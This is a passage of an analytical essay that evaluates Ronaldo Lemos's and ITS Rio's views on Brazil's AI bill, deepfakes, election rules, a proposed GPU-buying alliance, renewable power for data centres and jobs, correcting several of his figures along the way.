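Lemos wrote as if Brazil had not yet considered what it wanted from AI. But the government had adopted a national AI strategy in 2021, covering research, training, industry, public services and regulation. It began revising the strategy in December 2023, so he could fairly have called it out of date. Instead he didn't mention it, which is odd because the TCU report he quoted was part of the court's monitoring of the strategy.

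The TCU did say roughly what Lemos reports. In the passage he quotes, the court warns that the bill stresses AI's dangers at the expense of responsible development, and that excessive rules would divert time and money from investment to compliance. Gomes had every reason to play this down, but he similarly reports that the court saw risks in excessive or premature regulation and preferred flexible rules that regulators could revise as they learned. The court sent its ruling to the committee, which announced it on 24 April. According to ITS Rio, the criticism covered both main AI bills in Congress, not only the one Lemos was attacking. The TCU audits the government, and its opinion on a bill carries weight but does not bind Congress.

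Putting strategy before rules makes sense for industrial policy, because a country should know whether it wants to build its own AI before it decides which costs to impose on developers. It makes less sense when a faulty program refuses someone social assistance, because that person needs an explanation and a way to appeal, regardless of what Brazil decides about its place in the AI industry.

The same problem weakens Lemos's claim that there was no need to rush. The TSE's rules covered election campaigns but not welfare decisions or facial recognition, which Bioni and his co-authors say has worked badly in the state of Goiás. Two years later there was still no general AI law, and Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes companies that had to meet the TSE's strict requirements for the 2026 elections immediately. Lemos wanted a pause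 for careful thought, but a pause this long is hard to justify on the grounds he gave.

### What ITS Rio wanted instead

The technical note of 8 May 2024, which has no named author, is the fullest statement of what Lemos's institute wanted in place of the bill. It proposed rebuilding the text around competitiveness, risk control, and support for innovation.

On competitiveness, ITS Rio said the bill did not address jobs or the risk of a few large companies controlling the market. It borrowed its analysis from Britain's competition authority, which feared that companies controlling essential inputs would shut out rivals, that large companies would use their position to limit choice, and that partnerships between them would make this worse. ITS Rio wanted powers for faster antitrust action, and retraining for workers through Brazil's existing training bodies.

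More radically, ITS Rio wanted Congress to give up fixing risk levels in advance. Instead, each sector would regularly review how it uses AI and set the levels and duties based on evidence. The institute argued that lawmakers cannot foresee how the technology will develop, and that the bill already mixed up three ways of defining risk: by the features of a use, by its field, and by a company's place in the supply chain. It also counted more than 20 duties in the bill even for systems that were neither banned nor high-risk.

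This is a serious argument, but the 2023 bill had already addressed part of it by letting the authority update the lists of high-risk and excessive-risk systems, a power one senator tried to delete. Waiting for evidence also means that people must be harmed, or nearly harmed, before a sector's regulator has any evidence to act on. A short list in the law that regulators can extend seems a better compromise than no list.

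On innovation, the note's most concrete request was that the bill say authorities "must" rather than "may" promote sandboxes. ITS Rio also warned about cost, citing a European estimate that high-risk uses absorb 4 to 5 per cent of available investment. Unlike a start-up, a large company can spread that cost over many products. ITS Rio warned that successful start-ups would then sell themselves to the giants, so the law would strengthen the companies it was meant to restrain.

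### The reply, and the law in Goiás

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida reject the idea that regulation kills innovation. They argue that clear rules give companies legal certainty, and they cite Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, as proof that something popular can grow in a heavily regulated field. But the central bank worked with financial institutions to create Pix. The example shows that a regulator can help build a good product, but it is weak evidence about what compliance costs a start-up that has to build its own product.

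The three, who support the Senate's bill, criticise the AI law of Goiás. They say it puts the rights of developers and operators ahead of those of the people affected, devotes two chapters to attracting data centres, implies looser environmental rules and leaves enforcement to a unit under the state government, where politicians could interfere. They compare it to Texas, which deregulated to attract companies from Silicon Valley. They do not name Lemos, but he led the drafting of the law. Their criticism appeared in Folha, which publishes his column, fifteen months after he accused the Senate of copying Brussels.

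Both sides think the EU Act is too rigid, want regulatory sandboxes, and say Brazil must first decide what kind of country it wants to be. Bioni and his co-authors also asked the Chamber to give Cade, Brazil's competition authority, a stronger role in AI, which is close to ITS Rio's earlier request to the Senate. The two sides disagree most about whether the law should name high-risk uses in advance and give people rights against those uses.

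### Did the Senate meet his objections?

The Senate met some of them. It took just over seven months longer than planned and held four more committee hearings, one of them with Lemos. It left much of the enforcement to existing regulators, as a critic of the European model might want, but it kept the risk levels that ITS Rio wanted to drop. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) praised the final report for keeping the risk levels but regretted that it had weakened protections for workers. None of the later titles in ITS Rio's English selection is about the bill, so the Goiás law is the best guide to what Lemos has favoured since.

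The Chamber may still reopen most of the bill. Rodrigues and her co-authors list the questions that speakers at the Chamber's 2025 hearings left unsettled, including how to define AI, how to grade risks, whether to create a new regulator or strengthen ANPD, and whether developers should pay for training on protected works or only for commercial use. Their list supports Lemos's remark, made more than a year earlier, that consensus was lacking.

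In December 2026 the Chamber passed a separate competition bill that could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust supervision, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). The Senate decides next. ITS Rio may not regard this as enough, since it warned in a 2024 note that AI's supply chain differs from that of digital platforms and needs its own rules.

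## Which dangers of AI does the column take seriously, and what remedies does it propose?

Lemos's column of 25 April 2021 is about GPT-3, a language model the American company OpenAI had released the year before. Lemos called it the most powerful "autocomplete" ever built. OpenAI had trained it on an enormous amount of text to guess what comes next, so a user who typed "Harry Potter" and "Brazil" would probably get a new story about the wizard visiting Brazil. K Allado-McDowell had just published *Pharmako-AI*, which Lemos presents as the first book written jointly with GPT-3. Allado-McDowell fed in ideas, let the model develop them and then pruned the result like a gardener. The title comes from *phármakon*, a Greek word for both remedy and poison, and Lemos thought it suited AI in general.

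### Machines that do not understand

Lemos worried that GPT-3 did not know what it was talking about. He took the argument from Searle's Chinese room, in which a person follows a rulebook to handle symbols by their form (syntax) without ever learning what they mean (semantics). A computer program also handles symbols only by their form, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce understanding. Lemos said GPT-3 was excellent at syntax and knew nothing of semantics. He then asked what would happen if syntax became so good that people gave up on meaning altogether, and if algorithms with no idea what they were saying began to govern us.

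Lemos introduces the Chinese room as one of the most powerful arguments against "general" AI, meaning AI that emulates the human brain. But Searle grants that the room answers as well as a native speaker and denies only that it understands Chinese, so his argument sets no limit on what AI can do. Philosophers also dispute the argument. The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the room and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could become the whole system by memorising the rulebook and still not understand a word.

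The models have improved enormously since 2021. In a 2026 essay for the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, Fortes and Cocco report that GPT-5.4 solved an unpublished research-level mathematics question in one of eleven attempts, which deeply impressed the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Within months, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures, and they now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still disagree about whether any of this involves understanding. In *'Hype da IA' não pode rebaixar o pensamento humano* (Folha, 2026), Roque recalled Alan Turing's prediction that people would stop debating machine thought by the end of the twentieth century. She thought the debate still mattered, and warned that a lack of humility about what we know could lead to catastrophe.

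Lemos feared government by algorithm but proposed no remedy. His fear mostly still holds despite this progress, because it never really depended on Searle's argument. A family that wrongly loses its social assistance would need a way to appeal even if the program understood the rules perfectly. Understanding matters more when a system produces fluent nonsense and nobody notices. A system that does understand people may be harder to control, since it can predict what they will do.

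### Faked faces

In his February column *What Should You Do If Someone Creates a Deepfake of You?*, Lemos (2024) begins with the fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift that had just spread on X. Millions of people saw them before the platform removed most of them and temporarily blocked searches for her name. Lemos asks what anyone else can do if Swift's lawyers could not stop this.

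His answer is a list of practical steps for Brazilians:

- Save the images and record which accounts and platforms carried them.
- Notify the platforms, which must remove nudity posted without consent.
- Report the crime to the police, if possible to a cybercrime unit.
- Sue the people who spread the images, and any platform that was slow to act after the notice. The Marco Civil lets victims obtain connection records to help identify anonymous accounts.

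The column's discussion of deepfakes is among its most useful parts, and it relies on the Marco Civil's exception for intimate images. Lemos says that the law does not distinguish between real and fake scenes, and that many lawyers, himself included, think it already covers deepfakes. This is a reasonable reading of the takedown rule, but the criminal law often treated fakes as less serious, and Lemos is wrong about the penalties for images of minors. He gives a sentence of three to six years, which was the penalty for distributing real images. Brazil's child protection statute had a separate article, 241-C, for montages that simulate a child's participation, with a sentence of one to three years. The criminal code also had a lighter offence for making a montage that puts an adult in a nude scene.

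Lemos adds, without a source, that most pornographic deepfakes come from schools, where classmates make them to humiliate girls. He asks parents to explain the consequences to their children but asks nothing of the companies that sell the apps, even though he says some apps can produce a nude image from a single photograph. All four steps also come after the images are circulating, and his opening example shows how little such steps can achieve by then. Two years later, CGI.br's *A corrida do Brasil por poder computacional* (2026) said on its cover that deepfakes showed an urgent need for new ethical and legal rules.

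The other column, *Videos Can No Longer Be Trusted* (Lemos, 2024), appeared two weeks later, after OpenAI had shown Sora, a system that makes video from a short description. Lemos wrote that people had learned to doubt text and photographs but still took video as proof. ITS Rio had given the Senate a similar warning in *Aplicação e implicações da IA nas eleições e na disseminação de informações*, a set of slides on deepfakes in wars and elections.

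Lemos's main example is a bank that checks a customer's identity by asking them to turn their head for the camera. A thief could use AI to generate that video. Lemos doesn't mention that the thief would also need the customer's likeness and a way to feed the video into the bank's app in place of the camera's picture. His broader conclusion, that it will cost more and more to check who is on the other side of a screen, doesn't depend on those details.

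### The election rules

Lemos also warned that anyone would be able to use such tools to interfere in elections. A week later, on 27 February 2024, the TSE adopted rules for that year's municipal elections. Campaigns had to label material made or altered with AI. They could not use deepfakes to help or harm a candidate, even with the consent of the person shown. A candidate who did so risked losing their registration or, if elected, their office. Campaigns also could not use a chatbot to simulate a conversation with the candidate. The court made platforms liable if, during the election period, they failed to immediately remove certain content, including deepfakes, attacks on democracy and hate speech.

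In April Lemos cited the TSE's work as a reason not to hurry the AI bill. But the last of these rules went well beyond article 19, because it did not make platforms wait for a court order on each post. Lemos did not mention the conflict. He may have thought a stricter rule was acceptable for a few weeks of campaigning, or he may have approved only of the labels and the ban on deepfakes.

Startupi reported that the TSE kept strict requirements for the 2026 elections too. Such rules work best against official campaigns, because a candidate has much more to fear from the court than an anonymous supporter who sends a fake recording to private groups on the eve of the vote.

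### Buying chips together

Lemos proposed a remedy on a much larger scale in an August 2024 column, which appears in English as ITS Rio's *Against the Risk of Monopoly, a Global Partnership* (2024). The column reports on a meeting of researchers in Bellagio, Italy, about technodiversity, the aim that many countries, languages and communities build their own technology. A small group of countries and companies controls the computing power that AI needs, so all the planet's "intelligence" could end up in what Lemos calls an exclusive club. He fears an "epistemic disaster" that would endanger languages, cosmologies and ways of life.

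The column doesn't explain how one leads to the other, but the link is easy to infer. Whoever trains a model chooses what it learns from. If people everywhere get their answers from the same few models, whatever those models represent badly will gradually fall out of use, starting with languages that have little written text.

The group's solution imitated Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Researchers had met in the same town in 1999 to discuss why vaccines were so expensive, and Gavi grew out of that meeting. Nathaniel Heller, a participant in the 2024 meeting, suggested doing the same for GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Countries would work with international organisations and donors to combine their orders and get lower prices, guaranteed quantities and faster delivery. They would then set up national and regional training centres open to universities, which might,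 for example, build a Portuguese-language AI for Latin America and beyond. Lemos wanted Brazil to promote the idea through the G20, the group of large economies, or to include it in its own AI plan.

Several of the column's figures need correcting. The most striking is that universities did 60 per cent of AI research ten years ago and now do almost none. This cannot be true of AI research as a whole, since universities still publish most of the papers. The figure seems to come from a narrower finding in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) about results that take very large amounts of computing. Even among prominent models, Stanford University's AI Index counted 15 from universities in 2023, compared with 51 from companies and 21 from the two together. Academics no longer do the most expensive work, which is enough for Lemos's argument.

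He also writes that AI uses ten billion times as much computing power as in 2010 and that the amount doubles every six months. Fourteen years of doubling at that rate would multiply it by about 270 million. To reach ten billion, it would have to double every five months. This small error doesn't affect the argument. It matters more that he credits Gavi with vaccinating half the world's children. Gavi helps vaccinate about that many, but governments would have reached some of them without it.

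### Where the vaccine comparison fails

Gavi has advantages that a chip alliance would lack. Donors pay for most of what it buys, and it serves the poorest countries, which do not include Brazil. Many of the vaccines have several manufacturers, including low-cost producers in India, so a large, reliable order encourages them to compete. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and depends mainly on one manufacturer in Taiwan. When the richest technology companies are already buying everything Nvidia can supply, a group of middle-income countries has little to bargain with.

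Lemos cites the pandemic in Gavi's favour, but it shows how joint buying can fall short. Gavi helped to run Covax, a scheme for buying Covid vaccines jointly. Covax planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion, largely because rich countries had bought early and India, where its main supplier was based, restricted exports. Chips face the same two problems. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries, including Brazil, could buy, though it withdrew the rule that May.

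Chips also go out of date quickly. If the computing power used for AI really doubles every six months, it grows 256-fold in four years, and a training centre that could match the leading companies when it opened would soon be far behind. The alliance would have to keep buying chips and paying for electricity and engineers, whereas a dose of vaccine needs no further spending once someone has received it.

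Some of these problems shrink if a university adapts a freely available model to Portuguese, which takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch. Good data and skilled people may then be scarcer than chips. An adapted model would still carry much of what its original developers put into it, so it only partly resolves Lemos's fear. But a national model might not resolve it either. ITS Rio's text refers to "diverse and sovereign" models as though the two qualities went together, yet a Portuguese-language AI owned by the Brazilian state could be as useless to speakers of an Indigenous language as an American one.

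The Bellagio proposal does not appear to have produced an alliance. Lemos did not mention the proposal in slides he presented to the Senate in 2026, though he discussed India's own programme, which has 34,371 GPUs and a budget of 1.2 billion US dollars. The nearest working example is EuroHPC, through which European countries have jointly bought supercomputers since before the Bellagio meeting. Its members already had common institutions and money, which Lemos's alliance would have to find.

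The Brazilian government proposed its national AI plan, the Brazilian AI Plan, in July 2024 and launched it in 2025, according to *“IA para o bem de todos”?* (Grigoletto, Dela Silva and Gallo, 2025). Lemos called the plan excellent. It provided for R$23 billion over four years (then about four billion US dollars), with about a quarter for infrastructure and AI development and more than half for innovation in companies. That is a large sum for Brazilian science, but small compared with the seven trillion dollars that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted to raise, as Lemos had told his readers in February.

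### Selling clean power

In *Brazil's Path to Wealth Through Renewable Energy for AI*, Lemos (2024) proposes that Brazil earn money from AI by supplying the electricity it uses. ITS Rio dates the page to December 2024, but the column mentions a Senate vote on hydrogen and a new report from Google, which suggest that he wrote it in July. Google's greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48 per cent in five years, mainly because of data centres, although the company had promised to reach zero by 2030. Companies like Google will need clean power, and Brazil has plenty. They could build data centres in Brazil, or Brazil could use the electricity to make hydrogen for export. A reliable system of certificates would prove that the power was renewable and prevent anyone from selling the same clean energy twice.

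Brazil does have an advantage in renewable energy. Lemos says that 93.1 per cent of the country's energy in 2023 came from renewable sources, but that is true at most of its electricity. The Brazilian government puts the renewable share of electricity at around 90 per cent. Worland gives the same figure in *Can Clean Energy Make Brazil an AI Superpower?* and adds that the country already has good transmission lines. Lemos's figures for chips are less reliable. He writes that Nvidia shipped 100,000 chips in 2023 and that they use 7.3 terawatt-hours. Over a year, that works out at more than eight kilowatts each, about ten times what one such chip draws, so the 100,000 must refer to servers that each contain several chips.

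Lemos's slogan is that Brazil can become the "Nvidia of renewable electricity", but Nvidia is very profitable because its customers have few alternatives, whereas electricity has many sellers and some governments subsidise it. Converting power into hydrogen, shipping it and converting it back also wastes well over half of the energy. A certificate proves that a wind farm produced clean power, but not that anyone built a new one to supply the data centre. If nobody does, the data centre takes clean power that other users would have had.

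Lemos later raised some of the objections himself. His 2026 slides, *Regulação de Data Centers de IA no Brasil*, which name his law firm and Folha as well as ITS Rio, warn senators about Ireland. Data centres use 22 per cent of the electricity there, up from 5 per cent in 2015, and nearly all of them are around Dublin. The state spent a billion euros on emergency gas generators, and households paid about 100 euros more a year. The Malaysian state of Johor stopped approving some data centres in November 2025 because it was short of water.

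Lemos argues that Brazil is making the same mistake by concentrating its data centres around São Paulo. He proposes bigger tax breaks in the Northeast, where by his figures generating a unit of electricity emits about 40 per cent less carbon dioxide and uses half as much water. He admits that experts disagree about how much reservoir evaporation to count. Some dams use 2 litres per kilowatt-hour and others 60 to 80, and Sobradinho, one of the heaviest water users on his list, is in the Northeast.

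To keep data centres running when there is no wind or sun, Lemos recommends biomethane, a gas made from farm waste and vinasse, the liquid left over from making ethanol. He says vinasse alone could generate nine terawatt-hours a year, enough for 15 data centres of 100 megawatts, although at full load that amount would supply about ten.

The slides also show that the policy has stalled. In September 2025 the government used a provisional measure, which lapses unless Congress confirms it, to create Redata, a package of tax breaks for data centres. Companies had to use renewable energy, spend 2 per cent on research and keep 10 per cent of their capacity for the Brazilian market. The measure lapsed on 25 February 2026 without a vote in the Senate. Lemos blames a false choice between unreliable renewables and reliable fossil gas. He cites a projection of R$2 trillion in investment over ten years,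 though Inter Press Service's *Abundance of Renewable Energy Attracts Major Data Centers to Brazil* (2025) called such investments "still-uncertain".

The larger difficulty is that selling power to the big technology companies does little for technodiversity. Under Redata, as much as 90 per cent of a data centre's capacity could have served customers abroad. Data centres in Brazil would still reduce one risk. The professor Dora Kaufman told Inter Press Service that nearly 60 per cent of Brazil's data processing takes place in the United States, so a disaster or a blockade there could paralyse Brazil. But if an American company owns the data centres and decides which models run on them, the exclusive club that Lemos described in August 2024 remains just as exclusive.

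### Jobs

Lemos writes about work mostly in passing. In the Sora column he explains the theory behind Altman's fundraising, that AI will make whole industries obsolete, including Hollywood, banking, law, medicine and defence. He neither accepts nor rejects the theory, and adds that it may all be "a grand illusion".

Lemos had tried the technology on his own work in mid-2023. He was a week late with a book chapter called *Carregando... a cultura digital entre as fronteiras da civilização* and asked GPT-4 to write 20,000 characters in his style. It produced about 3,000, with an invented fashion blogger and two references that he did not check. The text also included a correct guess that he had owned an MSX computer as a boy, which frightened him. He wrote the rest himself and estimated that he had saved 45 minutes.

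The chapter is a comedy, but it makes a serious prediction that machines will soon write most texts and that before long nobody will care which ones. Lemos mentions that many people expect programmers to lose work, and he imagines a universal basic income to make up for lost jobs, but he doesn't say how a country would pay for it. ITS Rio's proposal to retrain workers, in its note on the AI bill, is more concrete than anything in these texts.

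### Loss of control

None of the titles in ITS Rio's English selection mentions superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI, and the columns on GPT-3, Sora, chips and energy do not discuss AI that acts against its makers' wishes. Lemos mentions "general artificial intelligence" in 2024 while discussing money and the chip market. The selection has few recent columns, so he may have since written about these dangers in Portuguese.

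Other Brazilians have warned of serious risks from AI. In June 2026 President Lula called AI a monster that could escape human control (Emilio, 2026, *Lula alerta para risco da IA*). In September *A urgente necessidade de desaceleração dos avanços da IA* (Frazão, 2026), a column on the legal news site Jota, called for AI's progress to slow down and pointed to an unexpected new consensus on containing its serious risks.

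That year Lemos urged the Senate to hurry, telling senators that Brazil had 18 to 36 months to secure its place in the global AI race. A country can build data centres quickly and still be cautious about what companies train in them, but in his slides Lemos asked for limits only on energy and water use. Technodiversity could also make a slowdown harder to arrange, because every new national training centre would add another government that had to agree.
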